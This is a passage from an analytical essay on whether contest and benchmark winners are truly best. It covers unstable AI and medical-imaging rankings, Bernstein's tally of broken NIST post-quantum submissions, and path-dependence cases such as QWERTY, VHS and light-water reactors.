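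Later studies of language models mostly agree, though none repeats the original exactly. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that when the mix of test questions changed, a model's accuracy varied over an average range of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. Some models changed places, but the leaderboard stayed broadly the same. In *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026), none of 17 models led on every task, and the best choices for four editorial jobs ranged in size from under 10 gigabytes to 81. Some of the differences may be due to the models not all receiving the same prompts.

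*DashArena* (2026), a benchmark in which eight models build interactive data displays, gave much steadier results. The same model came first in all 300 random samples of 100 tasks drawn from the full set of 120. Any two samples shared most of their tasks, so some of this agreement was to be expected. But leaving out a whole topic also never moved a model by more than two places. All the tasks were of one general type, which probably helped keep the rankings steady.

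A contest can also include more kinds of task without becoming longer. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75.

### Unstable rankings in medical imaging

The most thorough check of contest rankings comes from medicine. In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) collected 150 contests held up to the end of 2016, which comprised 549 tasks. The median task had only 20 test cases. They also obtained detailed results from 2015 segmentation contests and recalculated the rankings of 56 tasks under different rules.

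For each task, they first drew 1,000 random samples from the test cases, with repeats allowed, and ranked the entries again on each sample. Under the most common metric, the Dice coefficient, which measures how much two outlines overlap, first place was stable in only 21% of tasks. Under two metrics based on the distance between outlines, it was stable in 11% and 9% of tasks. In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could have come first if the organisers had left out a single case.

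The two distance metrics are similar. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between the program's outline and the correct one, and its variant ignores the most extreme 5% of gaps. Yet in one task, the entry that ranked last of ten under the original ranked first under the variant. Rankings also depended on which expert drew the correct outlines. When Maier-Hein and colleagues compared pairs of experts who had marked the same scans, the two experts' outlines produced different rankings in 2 to 8 of 13 comparisons, depending on the metric. This evidence is thin because ten of the 13 comparisons come from one task with five experts.

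Several contests ignored missing answers when they calculated the average, which rewarded teams for withholding results. Under such a rule, a quarter of the 419 losing entries would have won if their teams had submitted only their most plausible results. In 9% of the tasks, any team could have won this way.

These results are strong evidence that contests of that period often could not identify the best method, but they do not prove that the winners were bad. Random samples from 20 cases vary a lot, so a winner that loses first place in a few samples may still be the best entry.

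Tests have grown since then. The median test set in Reinke and colleagues' later sample had 102 cases, about five times as many, which should cut random noise by more than half if the cases are otherwise similar. Some recent organisers also publish the uncertainty in their rankings, and their results are mixed:

- *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a contest to detect early cancer in the gullet. The winner came first in 60% of random resamples. Under another common metric, a different team came first in 58%.
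- *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) describes a contest on eye disease. On one task the top two places were statistically secure, while third to ninth overlapped. On the other, no team was significantly better than any other.
- *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) reports five performance tiers instead of relying on a bare ranking, and one team was alone in the top tier.

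A contest can produce a clear winner, and its organisers can check whether it has. Researchers seem to check less often in ordinary papers, which also help decide what people adopt. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat the existing ones, but at most 13% included a test of whether the difference was statistically significant. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that the chance of a false claim exceeded 5% in 86% of the papers on classifying images and 53% of those on segmentation. Without the papers' raw results, they had to estimate from other data how often two methods succeed on the same cases, but the pattern held when they varied that estimate.

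### One try or every try

A score also depends on how often an entry has to succeed. Most AI benchmarks give credit for a correct answer on a single attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can be right every time on questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models the exam's 544 questions, which come in groups of four close variants.

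The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. Small failure rates compound when a model has to be right every time. If failures were independent, a model that succeeds 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

The stricter score also separated the leading models, which were within two points of one another on a single try but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on consistency. A company that wants help with drafts that a person will read anyway may reasonably ignore that difference. For a process that runs thousands of times without supervision, it could be the main reason to choose one model over another.

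The figures do not show how often these models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. Most of the remaining errors, 73%, involved visual perception. The exam also uses single questions and answers, and an agent that takes many steps has more chances to go wrong. (A contest could go further and score each entry on its worst results.)

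### Which conclusions does a score support?

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with intelligence tests and exams. They developed validity theory, in which validity is a property of a conclusion drawn from a score, so one test can support some conclusions and not others. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt the theory to machine learning and distinguish five kinds of conclusion, each with its own conditions for validity.

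| Conclusion | What it claims | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The method will do as well on new cases from the same source | The test cases are independent of the method, come at random from that source and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about others |
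| Conceptualization | It is good at the general task, such as classifying images | The problem, data and metric all represent that task well |
| Predictability | Nobody could do much better | Entrants tried varied methods on enough data, and the data include the relevant facts |
| Decision | People should use the score to make a particular choice | The choice reflects what people value, treats groups fairly and has no harmful effects on the wider system |

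If a contest keeps its test properly hidden, its design alone comes close to supporting the first conclusion. The others need evidence from outside the contest. ImageNet's rankings held up on new pictures but its absolute scores did not, so Freiesleben and Zezulka accept the benchmark as a measure of progress but not of how often a program will be right elsewhere.

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 shows how easily people can read too much into a contest result. Researchers had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years, and entrants used the data to predict how the children were doing at 15. The organisers received 160 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19, and the best for any outcome was 0.23. The scores may be low because the survey missed important facts about the families or because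 4,200 families are too few, so the scores alone don't show that nobody can predict how a child's life will go.

Making a winner the default or the standard is a decision, so it falls in the last row of the table. A user choosing a method for one job mostly needs to know whether the score reflects what that job requires. A standards body also has to consider what happens when everyone uses the same method. A contest that scores each entry separately doesn't measure those effects, which include lock-in and shared flaws, even flaws that no score could have shown.

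## How often does a winner hide a serious flaw?

Cryptography offers the best evidence on hidden flaws, because researchers keep attacking published methods for years and publish the attacks that work. MD5, a method for making short digital fingerprints of files, had a weakness from the time it appeared in 1992, but nobody publicly broke it until 2004. By 2010 the makers of the Flame malware were exploiting that weakness with a variant of the attack that was new to academic researchers.

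A contest winner can have a serious undiscovered flaw, as MD5 did, though MD5 did not win a contest. Organisers can reject entries that somebody breaks before the winner is chosen, but some of the remaining entries may be just as weak.

### A model of undiscovered flaws

In *Cryptographic competitions* (2024), Daniel Bernstein suggests a way to estimate this risk. He is a cryptographer who has entered and organised such contests, and a persistent critic of NIST.

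Let p(M) be the probability that somebody publicly breaks a proposal within M months, and p(∞) the probability that somebody ever does. Suppose a contest lasts 36 months, and the organisers then pick a winner at random from the unbroken entries. Those entries make up a share 1 − p(36) of the total. The entries that survive but have a flaw somebody will find later make up a share p(∞) − p(36). The probability that the winner is breakable is therefore

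(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

Bernstein illustrates the formula with invented numbers. Out of 1,000 proposals, researchers break 100 within 36 months and ten more by month 180. At least ten of the 900 proposals that survive to month 36 are therefore breakable, so the winner is breakable with probability at least 10/900, or about 1.1%. The probability could be higher, because researchers may break more proposals after month 180. Even 1% is high by cryptographers' standards. Bernstein points out that they worry about a user picking a weak key with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, which is less than one in a billion billion.

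The model assumes that proposals fail independently of one another. It also assumes that contest entries are no weaker than other proposals, and that the public eventually finds every flaw that attackers find. Bernstein calls the last two assumptions optimistic.

Researchers can know about a flaw before the public does. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses "have always existed" and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies told the US government but have not published their methods, so outsiders cannot yet include these flaws in a count of broken systems.

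### Why choosing the fastest entry can add risk

Organisers of cryptography contests often favour speed, because a method that is too slow may go unused. But designers can make encryption faster by weakening it, with shorter keys or fewer rounds of scrambling. For example, RSA, an older encryption method, runs faster with a 512-bit key than with a 2,048-bit key, but attackers can break the 512-bit version. Most contests therefore set a minimum security level, though an entry that only seems to meet it can still beat a slower one that really does.

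To include speed in the model, Bernstein divides proposals into a faster half and a slower half. Let p₁(36) be the probability that somebody breaks a faster proposal within 36 months. If F faster proposals enter the contest, the probability that none survives is p₁(36) multiplied by itself F times. Only then does a slower entry win. With f as the risk that a faster survivor is breakable, and s as the same risk for a slower one, the winner is breakable with probability

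p₁(36)ᶠ × s + (1 − p₁(36)ᶠ) × f, where the raised f stands for the number F.

Suppose researchers break 60 of the example's 500 faster proposals during the contest and eight more later. Of the 500 slower ones, they break 40 during the contest and two more later. The totals are the same as before, but f is now 8/440, or 1.8%, and s is 2/460, or 0.4%. If a contest has five faster entries, the chance that none survives is about 1 in 40,000, so a faster entry almost always wins. Choosing the fastest survivor therefore raises the risk that researchers later break the winner from 1.1% to 1.8%.

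The effect would reverse if late breaks were more common among the slower proposals, and Bernstein acknowledges that real data might show this. Speed can also make users safer, since a fast method leaves time for longer keys or extra rounds as a margin against better attacks. He doubts that users often get this added safety, because designers who propose a large margin risk losing the contest for being slow.

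### The fate of NIST's 69 submissions

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) followed the 69 submissions in the first round of NIST's post-quantum contest up to 1 November 2023. He counted a submission as broken if published research showed that its smallest version was easier to break than AES-128, a widely used cipher that NIST had set as the minimum for security.

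| Group | Submissions | Broken by November 2023 | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and advanced by NIST | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but passed over by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Many failures came quickly. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) reports that researchers had attacked eight submissions by the end of 2017, within days of their publication, though not every attack is a break. By the end of the first round, about 13 months after the deadline, researchers had broken 21 submissions. They broke the other 12 over nearly five years.

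For 20 of the 33 breaks, researchers had either demonstrated an attack or described one about as fast as ordinary decryption. One attack on a signature method called Rainbow, which NIST had advanced, took an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

In the model's terms, p(13) was 21/69 and p(∞) is at least 33/69. At least 12 of the 48 entries that survived the first round were therefore breakable, so a winner drawn at random from them would have had at least a 25% chance of being breakable, more than 20 times the figure in the invented example. The early failure rate does not look unusual for such contests, since researchers also broke five of the 15 entries to the AES contest within a year.

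Bernstein tested whether the true failure rates could be as low as 10%, the rate an optimist might expect after a round of public review. If each submission had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least 12 failures among 48 submissions would be about 1 in 450, and the chance of at least 10 among 28 would be about 1 in 4,000.

The 28 submissions that NIST advanced were not winners, however. NIST studied them for another three and a half years before it chose four methods in 2022, and all four were still unbroken in Bernstein's count. This is encouraging but weak evidence that winners are sound, because even if each had a 25% chance of failing, all four would survive almost a third of the time. Extra years of study can also miss a flaw. Researchers broke SIKE, another of the 28, just after NIST had kept it for a fourth round.

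Counting only final winners gives a lower rate. The seven contests that Bernstein lists in *Cryptographic competitions*, held between 1974 and 2023, selected 21 different methods. He reports a later mathematical break of one of them (5%), F-FCSR, which was among eight ciphers chosen by the European project eSTREAM. eSTREAM dropped it five months later. The US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) also had a serious weakness, a key that was too short, but critics objected to it before the government approved the standard, so the flaw was not hidden.

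The rate of serious hidden flaws rises to three of the 21 winners, or 14%, if faults in standard software also count. This adds AES and Kyber, the encryption method that NIST standardized as ML-KEM. Common AES software let attackers infer the key from how long the computer took. Kyber's reference software needed three rounds of emergency patches against timing attacks, according to *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) on Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog.

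Neither percentage is precise. The sample is small, some of the winners were still new in 2024, and Bernstein was not trying to list every flaw. On the other hand, six of the 21 came from CAESAR, a contest he organised, and nobody had publicly reported a flaw in them in almost five years.

### Did NIST choose worse than chance?

Oddly, in the 2023 count, the survivors NIST advanced failed more often than those it passed over. Ten of the 28 it advanced later failed, compared with two of the 20 it passed over.

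To see whether this could be bad luck, Bernstein imagined a chimpanzee picking 28 of the 48 survivors blindfolded, with each survivor failing independently with probability p. He then calculated the chance that at least ten of the 28 would fail while no more than 12 of all 48 did. If j is the number of failures among the 28 and k the number among the other 20, this is the sum of

C(28, j) × C(20, k) × pʲ⁺ᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁸⁻ʲ⁻ᵏ

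over every case where j is at least 10 and j + k is at most 12. C(28, j) is the number of ways to choose j submissions out of 28. The sum is largest when p is about 0.244, and even then it is only 0.0075. So whatever the failure rate, a random choice would look this bad less than once in 100 tries.

This calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is because it also requires the total number of failures to be 12 or fewer, which is partly luck and has nothing to do with how anyone chose. A more common test takes the 12 failures as given. Under that test, a random choice of 28 would include at least ten of them about 4% of the time.

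Both tests also treat the failures as independent, which they were not. Of the ten failed submissions that NIST advanced, four belonged to one mathematical family and were all broken by a single paper. Another two had merged into one system and were broken together. If each of these groups counts as one submission, NIST advanced six of eight failures, and a random choice would do at least as badly about 19% of the time. That drops to about 9% if the two failures NIST passed over also count as one, since one paper broke both.

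Bernstein himself warns against concluding that NIST was really worse than chance, because the failures are correlated. The high failure rate is harder to dismiss. With the same clusters merged, six of the 24 systems NIST advanced failed. If each had a 10% chance of failing, six or more failures would occur only about 3% of the time.

If the difference is real, it may be because NIST favoured speed and faster submissions were weaker. Bernstein finds this plausible but has not shown it. NIST listed features it liked in the submissions it advanced, but did not publish how much weight it gave each one.

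Cryptographers may also have spent more time attacking the submissions NIST advanced, because those were the ones people might use. The rest may have flaws that no one has found yet, and NIST's choices might even have been safer. If researchers broke six more of the 20 submissions NIST passed over and no more of the 28 it advanced, the failure rates would become 40% and 36%, and NIST would look slightly better than chance.

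Extra attention probably does not explain the whole gap. Several passed-over submissions closely resembled ones that NIST advanced, so an attack on one often applied to the other. Daniel Apon, who co-wrote NIST's reports on the contest, argued that research moves forward regardless of any standardization process. If he is right, attention cannot explain any of the gap. Bernstein notes that speed and attention could both have contributed, and that researchers could test the role of attention by studying how cryptographers spent their time.

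### What the count leaves out

Bernstein's rules can make the failure rate look too high or too low. A submission counts as broken if its smallest version fails, even if no one has broken its larger versions. The count also ignores repairs. For example, researchers broke the original version of a signature method called Picnic in the first round, and NIST advanced a new version that avoided the attack.

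On the other hand, a submission counts as unbroken if nobody can tell whether the best attack takes less computation than breaking AES-128. This matters most for lattice-based methods, where estimates of the computation an attack needs vary enormously. Flaws in later versions or in software don't count either.

The contest's rules may also have influenced which flaws people found. None of the known breaks came from a quantum attack, even though the contest was about resisting quantum computers. An entry failed if either a quantum or an ordinary attack beat the minimum, and for almost all entries the best ordinary attack was closer to doing so. Bernstein suggests this gave researchers a reason to work on ordinary attacks and neglect quantum ones.

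Researchers have done more work on attacks since the count ended, but in February 2026 the cr.yp.to blog (2026) still put public failures at half of the proposals, without a new tally. By then lattice methods had become the main concern. They made up 12 of the 28 submissions that NIST advanced, and none of the 12 was among the ten failures. If one general advance broke all 12, the failures would rise from ten to 22.

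Lattice methods have so far lost security gradually. A design from 2010 supposedly needed about 2¹⁵⁰ operations to break, but many small improvements in attacks reduced that number, and later designs had to use much larger lattices. The cr.yp.to blog lists further improvements from October and December 2025 and February 2026, each of which reportedly removes a few bits of security. Losing one bit halves the work needed for an attack.

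A supporter of ML-KEM argued that its risk was not severe, because no known attack used the structure of its lattices to beat general lattice attacks. Bernstein replied that the February paper reports such an attack. He seems to be right, but the attack saves a few bits, which is far from a practical break.

Anthropic's attack of November 2026 also exploits structure, but with a quantum computer. CIRG estimated that using it to break the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The group expects the attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever threaten the versions people use.

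Results from a second contest would test the 2023 figures better than more argument about the first. NIST (2026) has narrowed a separate contest for signature methods to nine candidates, and researchers could track all of its original entries in the same way.

### Fields without public attackers

In most fields, few people have a reason to attack a contest winner. A company that wins a medical imaging contest may never face a determined outsider trying to show that its program fails. Academic cryptographers, by contrast, earn publications by breaking other people's systems, which are public. Even so, Bernstein argues that there are too few experts for the number of proposals, and that contests add to the load by encouraging new ones.

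The formula still applies to such fields, but it helps to write it differently. Let q be the share of entries with a serious flaw, and d the share of those flaws that people find during the contest. The share of survivors with a flaw is then

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

For the NIST submissions, using only the flaws known by 2023, q is 33/69 and d is 21/33, which gives the same 25% as before. If another field had just as many flawed entries but people found only a tenth of them during the contest, about 45% of the survivors would be flawed. The organisers would have seen only about three failures among 69 entries, and could easily conclude that nearly all the entries were sound.

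NIST's percentages do not apply to these fields, because nobody knows q there and it could be much lower. Attackers search for encryption's weakest point, and one clever attack can defeat it completely. Usually nobody is trying to make a tumour-outlining program fail, so a fault that appears in one scan in a million may do little harm. It is also harder to say when such a program is "broken", because there is no benchmark like AES-128.

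Organisers could still follow cryptography in recording how hard people have looked for flaws. CIRG asks AI companies to report which systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they spent attacking each one. A method that ten experts tried and failed to break for a year has much better evidence behind it than one that nobody attacked, even though neither has a known flaw.

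## Why is a winning method hard to displace?

The economist Brian Arthur built a simple model of increasing returns to adoption, in which a method becomes more appealing as more people use it. He described it in a 1983 working paper and published the best-known version in 1989.

### Arthur's model

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an outdated one. People choose between them in random order, each when their old equipment wears out, and keep what they chose. Half prefer A for their own purposes and half prefer B. Each adoption of a technology raises its value to later adopters by a fixed amount, r.

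Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the subject, gives an example with numbers. To people who prefer B, B is worth 10 and A is worth 8 before anyone has adopted either. Each adopter adds 0.1. These people will nevertheless choose A once

8 + 0.1 × (adopters of A) > 10 + 0.1 × (adopters of B),

which means once A leads by more than 2/0.1, or 20 adopters. In general, people abandon their favourite when the rival's lead exceeds their own preference gap divided by r. For someone who prefers B, the choice changes like this as A gets ahead:

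| Adopters of A | Adopters of B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 12 | 14 | B |
| 50 | 40 | 13 | 14 | B |
| 60 | 40 | 14 | 14 | Either |
| 70 | 40 | 15 | 14 | A |
| 140 | 40 | 22 | 14 | A |

People who prefer A switch to B under the same rule. While neither technology leads by more than 20, everyone follows their own taste, so each new adopter moves the lead up or down by one at random, like a coin toss. Eventually the lead passes 20 by chance. From then on everyone chooses the leader, and the lead only grows. With these numbers, it takes 441 adopters on average for the lead to pass 20, and each technology is equally likely to win.

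A small subsidy for the losing method works only if it comes early. In the last row of the table, someone who prefers B would need a subsidy of more than 8 to choose it, four times the original preference gap.

Arthur's model can illustrate what a contest win might do, although it contains no contests. Suppose methods A and B are equally good overall, and A wins because the test cases happened to suit it. If ten laboratories adopt A because of the win, before anyone else has chosen, A's chance of taking over rises from 50% to 74%. A head start of 20 raises it to 98%, and a head start of 21 makes it certain. With a head start of k adopters, up to 21, A's chance is (21 + k)/42. This formula comes from the gambler's ruin, an old problem about coin-tossing, to which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* refers readers for the proof.

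The outcome depends heavily on r, the value each adopter adds. If r is only 0.02, the threshold rises to 100, and a head start of ten gives A a 55% chance of becoming the standard. A contest win can also lower the threshold by changing opinions. If it persuades people who prefer B that A is worth 9 rather than 8, their preference gap halves, and at the original r a lead of 11 is enough to make them choose A.

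Arthur also described a case in which, unlike in this illustration, it matters which technology wins. Everyone finds A worth 10 at first and B only 4, but each adoption of A raises its value by 0.1, while each adoption of B raises its value by 0.3. B would be worth more than A if each had been adopted more than 30 times, but nobody chooses B because A is always worth more to the next person. Contests usually compare methods when hardly anyone has used them, so they will tend to pick a method like A.

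Lock-in is not inevitable, even in theory. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread, and these tend to share a market. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Arthur also notes that two technologies can coexist if the benefits of popularity level off. In his model, nobody can wait, plan for what others will choose later, or own and promote a technology, though people do all three in real markets.

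### Where the added value comes from

After a contest, the winning method can become more valuable to later users for several reasons. Programmers write software for it, which later users get cheaply or free. Schools and employers train people to use it, and suppliers make parts that fit it. Funders pay to improve the method they have heard of, which some critics say also happens in AI research. Engineers learn from problems that appear in use, as in Arthur's example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once the designs had flown.

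Some of these improvements are real, so after ten years the winner may be much better than its old rivals. That makes the original choice hard to judge, because a test would compare a well-funded method with a neglected one.

Old equipment only partly explains why a winning method is hard to displace, because equipment eventually wears out. Puffert points out that none of the early railways' original equipment is still in use, but the gauge that won in Britain in 1846 is. Railways almost never replace wheels and track at the same time, so whichever is new has to fit the one already in use.

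Winning can also improve a company's reputation. Rao (1994), in *The Social Construction of Reputation*, studied American car makers from 1895 to 1912, when no specialised agencies rated cars for buyers. The earliest races mainly tested reliability, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Replication Study Spotlights Seminal 'Social Construction of Reputation' Findings* (2018), and races later became a way to advertise to a mass market. Henry Ford recalled that winning a race or setting a record was then "the best kind of advertising". Rao found that the more races a company had won, the less likely it was to fail.

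*Did victories in certification contests affect the survival of organizations* (Goldfarb, Zavyalova and Pillai, 2018) repeated the analysis and got the same result, even with further controls. But it also found that companies that came second or third, or merely took part, were less likely to fail, so the data could not separate the effect of winning from the effect of taking part. If reputation were the reason, wins should have mattered most where buyers had the least other information, and neither study found that.

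In its account of the replication, Rice Business mentions the alternative explanation that companies with good cars and good managers were more likely both to race and to survive. So the car races are weak evidence that winning itself creates a lasting advantage. The evidence is also about company survival, and a company can survive without its engine design becoming the industry standard.

### The QWERTY keyboard

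The best-known argument about lock-in concerns the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argued that events in the 1880s and 1890s left typists stuck with a poor layout.

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In his machine, metal bars swung up to strike the paper from below, and they jammed if the typist hit certain keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys over several years to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873. The machine cost $125 and sold slowly. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines.

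Rival designs then appeared that did not jam in the same way and could use any layout. One layout, the "Ideal", put ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words in a single row. But in the late 1880s instructors began to teach touch typing, and they taught it on Remington's keyboard. Employers bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that employers had. A company had little reason to retrain its typists on a better layout, since the typists could take the skill to another employer. Makers of rival machines could change their keys cheaply, and between 1895 and 1905 the main ones added QWERTY as an option.

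A typing contest played a small part in QWERTY's dominance. Frank McGurrin, a leading stenographer, challenged anyone to a match in Cincinnati, and a typing instructor named Louis Traub accepted. According to Shift Happens, a history of keyboards, each man brought his own machine, staked $250, took dictation for 45 minutes and copied handwriting for another 45, losing points for mistakes. McGurrin won by touch typing on a QWERTY machine.

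Popular accounts credit this match with making QWERTY the standard, but the two typists used different techniques on different machines, so nobody could tell how much the keyboard had contributed to the result. Puffert explains that David makes a more modest claim. The match helped to show that touch typing worked, and schools at the time taught it only for QWERTY.

David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". As evidence that the system was wrong, he cited the layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s supposedly showed that the layout's extra speed took no more than ten days to repay the cost of retraining typists.

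*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. It showed that the experiments behind the large claims for the Dvorak keyboard were unreliable, and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. It also showed that typists on other keyboards had won well-known contests. A particular problem with the Navy study is that Dvorak himself, then a naval officer, conducted it and wrote it up, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025). When the US government tested 20 typists in 1956, it found no case for switching.

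Part of David's account still holds despite this criticism. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis did not address the role of independent typing schools. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but gave no evidence that many did. A study of retraining measures the cost of switching as well as the quality of the keyboard, so the other layout could still be better for a beginner even if retraining is never worthwhile for an experienced typist.

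Galbraith and Kay argue that QWERTY was an excellent design for its first machines. Some letters' typebars had to sit side by side, so Sholes chose letters that rarely occur together. Typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would make neighbouring bars strike in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout.

This is good evidence that QWERTY was not an accident, but its advantage depended on a mechanism that manufacturers had mostly abandoned by the early 20th century. Galbraith and Kay also argue that the layout suits modern typing because it alternates between the hands, but they checked only the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common triples. Arthur thought lock-in usually happens when people sensibly choose a technology for existing conditions and those conditions then change.

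Computers have since removed one obstacle to switching, because users can change the layout in software. Most people still use QWERTY, probably because they would have to relearn typing for a gain too small to notice. So QWERTY illustrates how a default lasts, though it doesn't do much harm.

### Was the mistake avoidable?

In a later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argued that economists were using one term for three different situations. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on earlier events as well as on present conditions. Liebowitz and Margolis divide it into degrees:

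- **First-degree:** An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who once parted their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
- **Second-degree:** The choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- **Third-degree:** People could have known about a better option and had a practical way to get it, but they did not take it.

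Only the last is an avoidable mistake, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that such mistakes are common in markets. In Arthur's example, someone who knows that B will be better in the long run could buy the rights to it, sell it at a loss to early adopters or even pay them to choose it, and profit later.

Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the contest between the Betamax and VHS home video formats. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, twice as long as Sony's. Within months, VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. Liebowitz and Margolis found little technical difference between the formats apart from VHS's larger cassette, which allowed longer recordings, although many people believe that the worse format won. In terms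 of Arthur's model, buyers' preference for longer recordings outweighed Betamax's lead, which was still small compared with the eventual market.

Some experimental evidence also supports them. Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that in 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lasting lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets and found none. But people in a laboratory can learn quickly which product pays better. They might still get locked in to a method whose weakness takes ten years to appear.

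Supporters of path dependence reply that this kind of ignorance is what interests them. As Puffert recounts, David argued in 1987 that lock-in could happen too quickly, before anyone knew what the different paths were worth. Liebowitz and Margolis would usually call that second-degree path dependence, because nobody had the information to choose better.

Anyone who claims that an industry locked in a method too early has to show third-degree path dependence, meaning that a better option was available at the time. That option can be a procedure, such as testing the winner in realistic conditions or paying to keep a rival going, if its likely benefits outweighed the drawbacks of waiting. If no affordable test would have revealed the problem, the path dependence is second-degree.

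This standard is easier to meet when a contest's organisers chose the method than when a market did. A single buyer has little reason to try an unproven technology so that others can learn from the result. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals how good it is. Buyers acting separately can settle on the worse technology, while a central planner would consider the value of experimenting. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this outcome would be third-degree path dependence. A contest's organisers are in much the same position as Cowan's planner, since they can run more trials before choosing.

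Organisers also cannot always rely on an owner to promote the better method. Sony and RCA had products to sell, but a losing entry from a university is often free for anyone to use, so nobody would profit from subsidising its first users. In such cases, Arthur's assumption that nobody promotes the technologies is fairly realistic.

### Light-water reactors

The choice of a nuclear reactor design is a more serious case than keyboards or video recorders because safety was at stake. One demanding customer picked a design for its own purposes, without a formal contest, and other customers with different needs later adopted it.

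A light-water reactor uses ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or combine a gas coolant with graphite. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that light water came to dominate largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. When a market for civilian power stations appeared, light water was well ahead, and it was entrenched by the time the alternatives were ready.

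A submarine needs a compact reactor, and a navy can pay a lot for one. A power station has more room, but it has to produce cheap electricity and may have a city nearby. Much of the experience gained from years of service at sea therefore did not cover what an electricity company or its neighbours would want to know.

Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make the gas-graphite design the basis of the world's nuclear programmes. According to a history by Bupp and Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, the last gas-graphite plant was sold in 1967, to Spain, and ten years later no manufacturer offered one. By the end of 1975, Canada's heavy-water design was the only potential competitor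 left to the light-water reactor.

Whether the world ended up with a worse reactor is disputed. Cowan writes that light water "is considered inferior to other technologies". But two governments backed a rival for 15 years and customers still chose light water, which could mean either that it was the better product or that the American lead was already too large to overcome. Sales figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because no rival received comparable development and use.

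Cowan's case is therefore good evidence that an early customer can give a technology a lasting lead, but much weaker evidence of an avoidable mistake. To establish third-degree path dependence, a critic would have to show that planners in the 1950s or 1960s could have learned, at a reasonable cost, that another reactor would be safer or cheaper. That is harder to argue because the British and French governments paid for a large trial of an alternative.

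## What happened when encryption standards were chosen by contest?

Encryption contests usually have published rules and a list of entries, which the nuclear industry lacked when it chose its reactor. These records make it easier to see what the organisers knew when they chose and what they overlooked.

### How an open contest works

The organiser first publishes the requirements, such as a minimum level of security, and the judging criteria. Teams then submit a full description of their method, usually with working software. They publish all of it because a good cipher should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. In Bernstein's CAESAR contest, designers also had to analyse how somebody could hide a weakness in their cipher and state that they had hidden none.

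Next, anyone may try to break the entries. NIST told cryptographers in its *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* that such attacks had influenced which methods it chose and had led to corrections of design mistakes in methods it later standardized. The organiser shortens the list after each round so that experts can concentrate on fewer entries. After the final choice, a standards agency writes a draft, takes public comments and publishes the standard.

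Bernstein gives the number of entries that remained at each stage:

| Contest | Years | Entries at the start and after each round |
|---|---|---|
| DES | 1974–1976 | 1 |
| AES | 1998–2000 | 15, 5, 1 |
| eSTREAM | 2005–2008 | 34, 27, 16, 8 |
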